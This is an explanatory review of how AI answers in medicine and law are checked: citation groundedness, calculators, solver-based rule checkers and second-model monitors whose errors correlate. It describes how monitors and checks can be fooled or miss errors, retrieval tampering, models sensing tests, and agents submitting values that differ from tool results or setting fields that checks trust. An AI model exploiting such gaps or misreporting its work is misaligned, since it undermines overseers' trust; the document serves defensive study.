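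When the system had to find the decisions itself, each model's accuracy fell by 14 to 16 percentage points, while groundedness fell by only 2 to 5. The models stayed about as faithful to the passages they received, even when those passages were less useful. A high groundedness score is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right documents.

The accuracy scores probably understate the answers' quality, because an answer loses points for any correct claim the expert left out, and lawyers can often reach a sound answer from different cases. Groundedness has a similar flaw. When Zhao and colleagues examined 25 unsupported claims from one model in each of two conditions, 58% of the first set and 40% of the second were real hallucinations. The rest were mostly reasonable background statements or syntheses that the judge had failed to match to a passage. The researchers conclude that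 between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinated.

They also repeated the grading with two other judge models, whose verdicts on claims correlated with Gemini's at 0.68 and 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This agreement is moderate to strong, but the judge models could still share the same mistakes about law. The answering models were also small or fast, not the strongest available.

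### Checking an answer claim by claim

Judging claims one at a time is useful outside benchmarks because a system can do it before anyone reads the answer. The system splits a draft into claims, compares each with the passage it cites, and releases the draft, rewrites it or refuses to answer. A good checker distinguishes a claim the source contradicts from one the source doesn't mention. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), a benchmark for legal claims, uses the labels Supported, Refuted and Not Found.

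How well retrieval ties an answer to documents depends on the test for support. In *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a sentence passes if it cites a retrieved passage and either shares at least 10% of its words with that passage or has an embedding similarity of at least 0.40. The system gave correct, grounded answers to 98.3% of questions about housing law, and its checker found no hallucinations in the final answers.

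But such a checker can miss the worst errors. Suppose a drug label reads "Reduce the dose by half when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min". An answer that adds "Do not" to the start shares 12 of its 14 words with the label, far above the threshold. A stricter checker uses a model to judge whether the passage implies the claim. This should catch the added "not", but the model can make its own errors.

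A single verdict on the whole answer can also be too blunt. The retrieved documents may support one claim, support another only under certain conditions and contradict a third. Kan (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, handles each claim separately. The system scores every claim against every passage for support, conflict and limitation, and keeps the highest score of each kind. It then gives the claim one of four statuses:

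- **Certified:** the system may state the claim directly.
- **Condition-limited:** it may state the claim only with the condition attached.
- **Conflicting:** it must report the disagreement or risk.
- **Omitted:** it leaves the claim out.

For drug X, "give the usual dose" should be condition-limited, because the label allows it only when the kidneys clear at least 30 mL/min.

On 319 test questions, Kan's system made no unsupported critical claims, while 8.8% of the critical claims from a version that only retrieved documents were unsupported. Kan's system chose the right overall response (answer fully, answer partly, report a conflict or abstain) 90.0% of the time. These results are weaker than they look, because the labels counted as correct came from rules used to build the dataset, and a human audit confirmed only 73 of the 100 labels checked. Most disagreements were about whether a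 claim needed a condition, which matters when a dose depends on kidney function.

Kan also found that the type of question alone predicted the right response 89.3% of the time. Shuffling the evidence lowered the system's score only to 80.9%. The high score for choosing a response therefore comes largely from regularities in the questions and is a poor measure of how well the system weighs evidence.

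### When sources conflict or someone has altered them

If a search returns both the old and the new label for drug X, one label supports the claim that the patient needs the full dose and the other contradicts it. Kan's method of keeping the highest score of each kind would preserve this conflict if both labels are scored correctly, whereas averaging could hide it. Detecting the conflict does not resolve it, and neither does counting sources, since a collection may hold five copies of the old label and one of the new.

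The law settles many conflicts between sources by their rank and date. When Magesh and colleagues queried Lexis+ AI, it wrongly answered that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had not settled a question about retaliation against employees who take medical leave. The answer cited older rulings by lower courts alongside a recent Eleventh Circuit ruling that had settled the question. Software can apply these rules only if it has reliable records of which court decided each case and what later happened to the case. Some conflicts remain open even then, and de Martim argues that a system should flag these for a person to interpret.

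Tampering is harder to notice because an altered document may not conflict with anything. Someone with access to the collection could change a threshold in a label, and the model would then cite the altered sentence accurately. Checking the claim against its source would not catch the change, because the source supports the claim. The model's own knowledge is also weak protection, since Augenstein's group found that misleading passages can easily change models' answers, even about facts that never change.

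The defence has to come from outside the text. An organisation can restrict who may add or edit documents, record where each document came from, and compare each document with the issuer's official copy. For legal texts, de Martim proposes that every retrieved provision carry a record of the official acts that made it valid.

### Whether a citation lets the reader check

Karnatak and colleagues argue that a citation alone does not give readers a practical way to check a claim. Readers can dismiss an invented case once they find it doesn't exist. With a real case, they must find the relevant passage, decide whether it states the court's ruling or a passing remark, check that the case is still good law, and compare the passage with the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this problem with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. A tool asked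 whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might cite a real case that does not say what the answer claims.

Thomson Reuters counters that lawyers can usually spot a wrong answer quickly by opening its references and using KeyCite, Westlaw's service for flagging cases that are no longer good law. KeyCite helps with overruled cases, but it cannot show that a tool has reversed the meaning of a valid case. Errors of reasoning contributed to most of the Westlaw tool's hallucinated answers.

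The Canadian benchmark suggests that checking can take longer than research. The experts needed two to three hours to answer eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes per question. They later took more than an hour per question to judge whether the documents found by several search methods were relevant, although Zhao and colleagues had expected this task to be faster. This was not a controlled comparison, and a lawyer checking one answer would normally have fewer documents to read.

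The public defender found the mismatch by reading the cited case, which would have been much harder without a citation, so the argument goes too far if it means that citations are useless. Karnatak and colleagues say what evidence would count against their argument: tools whose sources consistently support each important claim, lawyers who can verify answers in realistic working time, and an effective way to correct errors. Magesh and colleagues tested only the first of these.

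Some documents are also harder to check than others. A nurse can compare a dose with one highlighted sentence in a drug label in less than a minute, but a tenant without a lawyer may be unable to tell a ruling from a remark in a long judgment. Even the nurse can check only what the assistant cites, so she cannot tell from the highlighted sentence whether the search missed a newer label or a warning about another drug the patient takes. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore proposes showing reviewers likely omissions as well as unsupported claims. This helps reviewers decide where to look, unless the tool that marks omissions misses the same information.

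## Calculators, databases and rule checkers

A retrieved drug label can supply the rule that patients with a kidney clearance below 30 mL/min get half the usual dose of drug X. Ordinary programs are good at the remaining steps of calculating the patient's clearance and applying the rule. Calculators, database queries and rule checkers can serve as exact checks, which run on ordinary program logic and always give the same verdict for the same input.

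A program can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Afoud and Wu (2026) write in *VReAct*, a design for checking AI agents, that determinism provides "repeatability, not correctness". A bug produces the same mistake on every run, and even a bug-free program judges only the values it receives, without being able to check whether they describe the patient.

### A tool call, step by step

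A language model produces only text, so it uses a calculator by writing a request that another program carries out. That program first gives the model a description of each available tool and the values the tool needs. In the dosing case, the call then has four steps:

1. The model chooses the creatinine-clearance calculator from the list.
2. It finds the patient's age, weight, sex and creatinine in the record and writes them into the request.
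3. The surrounding program runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's input.
4. The model reads the result and uses it to choose a dose.

Only the calculation in step 3 is exact. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, lists ways the other steps fail. Some models never called the tool, and others wrote requests that the program could not run. Some called it five or more times and still answered wrongly. Others received the correct value from the tool but submitted a different one. Strong models such as Gemini 3 Pro tended to skip the tool or replace its result. Developers can prevent models from replacing the result by having the program copy it straight into the output.

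### The kidney calculation

For a woman, the Cockcroft–Gault formula is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine)

with age in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL. For the patient in the dosing example, whose creatinine is 1.6, it gives the 25 mL/min worked out earlier. This is below 30, so she should get half the dose.

If the model writes 1.06 in the request instead of 1.6, the calculator still applies the formula correctly and returns about 38 mL/min. The patient then gets the full dose, which is twice what the label allows.

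A program can catch some slips by rejecting impossible inputs. Many laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, in which the patient's value is about 141. If the model entered 141 as mg/dL, a range check would stop the calculation, because no patient has such a value. It would not stop a miscopied value of 1.06, which is an ordinary creatinine level. To prevent that error, the program could take the number directly from the laboratory database, so the model never has to copy it.

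### Error rates with and without a calculator

*Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) found that, over 10,000 trials, purpose-built medical calculators reduced errors more than retrieved documents or a general code interpreter did. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that built 2,164 calculators from the medical literature and chose among them to predict patients' risks. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,100 patient notes, both with extra training for the task. One version extracted values from the notes for calculators that GPT-5.5 had written, and the other answered directly.

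| Experiment | Wrong without calculators | Wrong with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Goodell and colleagues, GPT-based models | 64% | 4.8% |
| Goodell and colleagues, Llama-based models | 88% | 16% |
| *AgentMD*, compared with GPT-4 alone | 59.1% | 12.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 30.5% | 13.3% |

The rows use different questions and models, so results should be compared only within a row. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* discusses the first three results and concludes that validated tools should do the computing while models choose the tools and explain the results.

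Part of the gain comes from having the right formula. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added each calculator's written specification to the model's input and left the model to apply it. The error rate of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, fell from 48.1% to 18.5%. A large share of the errors therefore came from misremembered formulas, which retrieval could fix. The test does not measure how well the model calculates unaided, because the model could also run Python code and may sometimes have done so in both conditions.

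Zhong and colleagues examined their system's 146 remaining wrong answers. In 80 of them, the model had extracted at least one wrong value from the note. One patient was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, but the model recorded that he did not have high cholesterol, so his heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. The model extracted 97.5% of values correctly, but a calculator needs about six values on average, and one wrong value can change the result.

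The other 66 errors arose after the model had extracted every value correctly. Most came from faults in the calculators and mismatches with the answer format. One calculator, which converted doses between steroids, searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because the second name contains the first, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug, and recommended 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. GPT-5.5 had tested each calculator on eight random examples and fixed the failures it found, but eight examples may not cover every branch of a program.

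People make such mistakes too. Krohn-Grimberghe audited the 55 calculators that supplied the answer key for MedCalc-Bench and found more than 20 errors. In a score for chronic illness, a misspelling of "liver disease" removed the points for that condition from every patient who had it. An exact tool repeats a mistake like this for everyone it applies to. This consistency also makes the mistake easier to fix, because correcting one line corrects every later result.

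### Looking up a patient's record

Most of these experiments gave the model a finished note and named the calculator. In practice, a clinician may ask a vague question, and the model has to find the data. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 such tasks. A task might ask how risky a patient's chest pain was without naming a score. Each model could query a database modelled on hospital records, search the web and run Python code.

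Claude Opus 4.5 did best, choosing 67% of the required calculators and retrieving 71% of the required data, but only 34% of its calculated results were correct. Errors at each stage carried over to the next. GPT-5 queried the database about four times per task but ran Python only about six times per hundred tasks, doing almost all of its arithmetic without it. Some models queried tables that did not exist and kept doing so after error messages.

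These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. Training also changes how often a model uses its tools. After Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to look up formulas, query the database and calculate in code, the share of required data it retrieved rose from 9% to 71%, but its share of correct results rose only from 3% to 15%.

A query can also run without an error and return the wrong row, for example if the dosing assistant requests the patient's first creatinine result instead of her latest. Krohn-Grimberghe saw a similar problem in notes that described several hospital visits, where models sometimes took values from the wrong visit.

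### Checking a decision against written rules

A calculator produces a number, while a formal rule checker tests whether a decision agrees with a policy. Before anyone uses the checker, a person or a model translates the policy into logic. The result is the specification, which for drug X needs only two rules:

clearance < 30 → dose = half

clearance ≥ 30 → dose = full

For each case, a model then extracts the facts and the proposed decision from the text and writes them in the same notation. A solver looks for values that make the rules, the facts and the decision all true. If none exist, the decision contradicts the policy. To check whether the policy requires the decision, the solver replaces the decision with its opposite and searches again. If it finds no values this time, the policy requires the decision.

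| Facts the checker receives | Proposed dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance is 25 | Full | Contradicts the rules |
| Clearance is 25 | Half | Follows from the rules |
| No clearance given | Half | Possible but not settled |
| Clearance is 38, from the wrong creatinine | Full | Follows from the rules |

The third row is useful because the clinic can see from it which fact is missing. The last row has the same problem as the calculator, in that the solver's logic is correct but the number it was given is false.

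With more rules, a solver can find combinations that people and models overlook. Amazon Web Services sells a checker of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues illustrate it with a park's admission policy in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A senior visiting in the low season has $35.40, and a chatbot wrongly replies that this is not enough. The reply looks right because the ordinary price is $35.75, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted it. The solver found that the visitor can buy $15 of park credit for $9, which brings the total to $35.34 even though using credit reduces the senior discount.

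### Soundness and completeness

A rule checker is sound if it never approves an output that breaks the rules, which means its catch rate is 100%. It is complete if it approves every output that obeys the rules, which means its false-alarm rate is zero. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

For rules as simple as those for drug X, a correctly built solver is sound and complete with respect to the formulas it receives. But the clinic wants to know whether the dose follows the label and suits the patient, and a correct result about the formulas doesn't settle that, for three reasons.

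Policies often state a general rule and give the exceptions elsewhere. An and colleagues automatically translated the refund policy of the airline Ryanair into logic. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later allows them in special cases, such as when the airline denied the passenger boarding. The translation turned both statements into absolute rules, and the solver found that they contradict each other for a passenger denied boarding.

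A solver cannot detect a translation error that leaves the rules consistent. If someone wrote "at or below 30" for drug X, the rules would not contradict each other, but a patient with a clearance of exactly 30 would get the wrong dose. Krohn-Grimberghe found this kind of error in the program for a pneumonia score. The program used a threshold of 19, but the published score uses 20.

Some sentences also have several reasonable translations. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses the requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated", which might mean that a request needs any valid credential or that both sides must present certificates. A common solution is to have a model translate the sentence many times and keep the most frequent meaning. The formula chosen this way was unsafe in five of 20 cases that experts reviewed.

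Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the candidate formulas from strict to loose. At each step to a looser formula, a solver computes exactly which extra situations that formula would allow, and a model judges whether these still satisfy the original sentence. The search stops at the first rejection. A wrong rejection leaves the rule stricter than necessary but still safe to enforce, so only a wrong approval can let a violation through. The method chose safe formulas in all 20 cases. In a further 152, Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe choices, but they inspected only cases that a model had flagged, so there may be more. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, judged the steps and flagged the suspect cases, so one misreading could affect all three.

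People can correct a translation if they can see what it permits. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in readable form which requests a cloud-security policy allows. A model can simplify the description, but the tool discards the simplified version if a program finds that it departs too far from the policy. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

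The checker uses only the facts that the model extracts from a case. An and colleagues list ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits among the causes of error. If a note gives one creatinine value from admission and another from a check-up in spring, "her creatinine" could mean either, and the checker will accept whichever value the model picks.

A decision can obey every rule and still do harm. The two rules for drug X cover only kidney clearance, so a patient who is allergic to the drug can pass the check. Afoud and Wu give a programming example in which a repair can pass the test attached to a bug report without fixing the bug. Adding rules helps with known omissions, but the solver cannot detect a danger that nobody has encoded.

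### How accurate is Amazon's checker?

An and colleagues tested their system on 563 answers to questions about policy documents. A third of the answers were wrong. They checked each answer three times. Nobody corrected the automatic translations of the policies beforehand. To reduce errors in reading the answers, the system used three models to translate each one into logic, and by default it approved an answer only if all three translations agreed. An and colleagues compared the system with language models that judged the answers directly.

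| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three translations | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges that must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |

The checker approved few wrong answers, but it withheld approval from about 85% of correct ones. LINC, an older solver-based system, approved only 0.2% of the wrong answers and 6.6% of the correct ones.

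Amazon summarises its result as 99.4% soundness, which An and colleagues define as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The checker made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. But it approved only 179 answers in total, so about one approval in 18 was wrong.

The measure also depends on how often the chatbot errs. In this test, a checker that approved everything would have scored 67%. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, the same checker would score 99%. An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. That makes sense for a company running a chatbot, but someone about to act on an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. The paper, like an earlier version by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), describes the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the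 checker approves, as near zero. In the test it was 1.8%.

An and colleagues argue that withholding approval is not a failure, because the system can revise the answer or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision with the checker's feedback raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. However, these approvals came from the checker itself, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to be approved. In the main test, 14 questions had no answer in the source document. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's checker approved an answer to one of them, while a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge approved answers to all 14.

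Human correction of the policy translation reduced both kinds of error. For the Ryanair policy, several hours of work cut wrong approvals in 62 test cases from two to none and raised right approvals from 11 to 20, out of 44 correct answers. The editors had held out only about a third of the cases while making their corrections, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. In the main test, An and colleagues made many of the wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, and errors that chatbots make in use may be harder to detect.

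### Why computer-checked mathematics is easier

The same kind of logic works much better for mathematical proofs. Proof checkers such as Lean test every step of a proof against fixed rules of inference. Mathematicians have often already translated the background theory, as An and colleagues point out, so a model has to translate only the new problem. Proofs also don't depend on the circumstances of a patient or customer, which someone could record wrongly. And a valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, whereas a dose that follows the label may still harm the patient.

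The formal statement must still express the theorem people have in mind. A mathematician can check this by reading the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is. But a hospital's policy may contain hundreds of rules, and each new patient brings new facts to translate.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber used Lean to check their proof that the method always selects safe formulas if the model never wrongly says yes. Lean cannot confirm that Claude meets this condition when it reads an English sentence, and in at least three of the 152 further cases Claude did not.

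### Which rules can a program check?

Many rules mix facts with judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. If the firm leaves that decision to code, the program might clear every disclosure that mentions any conflict.

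Rhodes asked whether language models can tell which conditions a fixed procedure can check and which require judgement. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, they often disagreed, and GPT-4o was the most cautious, labelling only 1% of the judgement conditions as checkable.

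The pattern changed on 73 rules from a deployed credit agent, an AI system that works on lending. Of the 24 rules classed in the answer key as needing judgement, GPT-4o labelled 71% as checkable, Sonnet 62%, Llama 46% and Opus 29%. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name data fields. One rule forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can easily read the field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm what the agent had recorded.

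Requiring all four models to agree did not solve the problem. They unanimously classified 41 of the 73 rules as checkable, but seven of those needed judgement. Disagreement would have sent those seven to closer review, but the models all made the same mistake.

Rhodes therefore tested the checks themselves, using a procedure called COVER. A model writes the check that a rule seems to require, and the system accepts the check only if it reads fields that the agent cannot alter, responds when their values change, and gives the same verdict after neutral rewording of the record. COVER sent 20 of the 73 rules (27%) to code, three of them wrongly, for a precision of 85%. Unanimous agreement was almost as precise (83%) and sent about twice as many rules to code (56%).

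The evidence comes from one company's rules, and their classification is debatable because 20 of the 24 judgement rules also have a mechanical part. If those 20 are counted as checkable, only four judgement rules remain, of which GPT-4o misclassified three and Opus one. The models are also old. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, calling 92% of the 24 rules checkable, but that is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. A clinic or lender with a fixed set of rules can have people sort them before deployment, so that it doesn't depend on the models' labels.

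### Keeping program checks apart from model judgements

Systems often combine program checks with model judgements and report only the joint result, so readers cannot tell what each contributes. VReAct separates the two, calling a check in ordinary code a gate and a check by a model a judge. Gates run first because they take almost no compute, and only work that passes them goes to a judge. A controller enforces every rejection, so the agent cannot ignore one. After a fixed number of failures, the system stops and reports which check failed.

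Afoud and Wu tried part of this design on five questions that each require four linked facts, using a small Llama model with 8 billion weights. They compared five versions of the agent over 47 runs. The two versions without checks ran until they hit a limit and never gave an answer. The version with gates but no judge answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. Its second pass through the questions repeated the first exactly, so it answered four of the five questions correctly. Across the versions with checks, gates led to eight corrected answers and judges to one.

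The gates may not have caused the improvement, because the versions with checks also had loop controls, one of which stopped the agent from repeating the same search. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have prevented the endless runs. The pilot also could not measure how well gates catch confident wrong answers, because no version gave any.

In one failed run, the agent had to identify the son of an Italian navigator who explored the east coast of North America. It divided the question into four steps, matched the wrong person in the second, and arrived at James Cook in the third. Every gate passed the intermediate answers because each had the right form and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. Another gate could have detected that the third step required a region and got a person, but the pilot did not include one.

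The only correction that came from a judge was for an answer that was just a blank placeholder. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line gate for this error. They suggest using model judges during development and writing a gate for any error that recurs. In a few informal runs with larger models, the agents did produce fluent answers that their evidence did not support. The judge rejected some of these after every gate had passed them.

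## A second model as monitor, and whether its errors are independent

Program checks work on numbers and fields, but many errors are errors in interpreting the evidence. A second model used as a monitor can look for these, such as the invented dose for elderly patients in the dosing case, even if nobody wrote a rule against them. But a monitor is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks.

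### What a monitor reads and returns

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. For the dosing assistant, a monitor could read four kinds of evidence:

| What the monitor reads | What it might notice | What it can miss |
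|---|---|---|
| Output: the recommended dose and the reasons given | The label contains no such dose | How the assistant arrived at the dose |
| Reasoning: the text the model writes before answering | The assistant noted that the creatinine result was three weeks old and used it anyway | Anything that influenced the answer but does not appear in the text |
| Actions: tool calls and their results | The database query requested the first creatinine result, not the latest | An error in the record itself |
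| Internal activity: the numbers inside the network as it runs | A pattern that usually accompanies false statements | Errors the model has no sign of internally |

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says it is now common to have a language model monitor an agent by reading the agent's actions, written reasoning or both.

The simplest monitor returns a yes or a no. Others return a probability that the output is wrong, which lets a clinic set the level at which a pharmacist is brought in. A monitor can also identify the suspect step and explain its objection, although the explanation may also be wrong. If a decision can't be undone, the monitor has to return its verdict before anyone acts on the output.

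Monitors that read internal activity are often linear probes. A probe multiplies each number in one layer of the network by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using statements they know to be true or false. Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. In other work, Anthropic found a workspace inside Claude that holds content absent from the model's output. A monitor that reads only the output would miss this content.

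Testing any monitor has become harder because models sometimes infer that they may be in a test. If this changes their behaviour, the test is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by using more realistic scenarios in Petri, its automated tool for auditing models' behaviour. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

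### How a monitor can know more than the model it checks

A monitor adds information only if its weights or its input differ from the assistant's, so a copy of the assistant that rereads the same record adds none. Another company's model may have learned a fact that the assistant never did, but a reliable way to add information is to put it in the monitor's input, such as the pharmacy's list of the patient's other medicines or the hospital's guideline on prescribing for patients with weak kidneys.

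A monitor can also compare many cases. Suppose the assistant always calculates doses from the first creatinine result in a patient's record. Each dose looks reasonable by itself, since the value is real and the arithmetic is right. A monitor that reads a month of decisions together with the laboratory data could find the pattern.

### When two checkers miss the same error

Two checkers' misses are independent if knowing that one has missed an error gives no information about whether the other has missed it too. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates, the shares of wrong outputs that each fails to flag. The share that both miss is

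P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if the checkers tend to miss the same errors. The formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to analyse pairs of models that judge the same claims.

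Suppose an assistant has recommended 1,000 wrong doses and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If ρ, the correlation between their misses, is 0, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 doses. If ρ is 0.3, both miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%, or 37 doses. Of the 100 errors that one checker misses, the other catches 90 when ρ is 0 but only 63 when ρ is 0.3.

Making checkers more accurate can help more than making them more diverse. In this example, reducing ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the joint miss rate from 3.7% to 2.8%. Halving both individual miss rates while leaving ρ at 0.3 lowers it to 1.7%.

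Misses can be correlated even if the checkers share no flaw, because some errors are harder to spot than others. If two checkers always catch the obvious half of wrong doses, and each independently misses 20% of the other half, then each misses 10% of all wrong doses. Both miss 2%, twice the 1% that multiplying their overall miss rates would predict. A company that multiplies two average miss rates will therefore usually underestimate how many errors get past both checkers.

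### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Long before language models, engineers proposed protecting against software faults by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all and accepting the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

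*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

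Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59, but that is the highest possible when one program fails almost three times as often as the other. The two may still have given different wrong outputs on some of those tests, in which case comparing them would have raised an alarm.

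About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line both when the angle at one of them is 0 degrees and when it is 180 degrees, and handled only one of these cases. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. These mistakes came from gaps in understanding that several people happened to share, not from the specification.

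The experiment covered a single task and fairly short programs, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and the pair argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports a milder result from 20 programs, with less than 12% of 61 faults correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and both of the difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Two monitors that rely on the same ambiguous drug label can share errors in the same way.

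### Shared errors in language models

Language models learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so they are likely to make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a larger set of models and mostly harder questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

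A monitor is likely to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the grader's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models acting as judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher marks even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

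They also compared each of 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, replacing both the assistant and its monitor with stronger models will reduce the number of errors, but the two models will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

More monitors do not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth as

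effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

where k is the number of judges and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a ρ̄ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

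Some of these errors are disputable, because people often disagree about such sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many votes as panels of models. That comparison favours people because the human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake shared by most people could not be counted as a mistake.

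### Checkers that work differently

A probe, which reads a network's internal activity, might fail on different cases from a model that reads text. Gorbett and colleagues compared the two using 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. Each model judged fixed claims, such as which of two numbers is larger or whether a film review is positive. The researchers recorded the model's yes-or-no answer and, separately, the output of a probe on its internal activity. They adjusted the thresholds so that both methods accepted the same number of claims.

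| | Correlation between errors (ρ) | False claims that both checkers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Two models' answers | 0.25 | 13.3% |
| Two probes | 0.28 | 9.1% |

The probes jointly missed fewer errors than the models, almost entirely because each probe was more accurate. In the formula above, the term for independent misses fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the term for correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison also favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without examples and without reasoning first.

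When two checkers make the same error, they agree, so the error is hard to find without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both checkers about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that one number is greater than another and also that it is less, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions of this kind proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test missed the remaining errors because at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, without contradicting itself.

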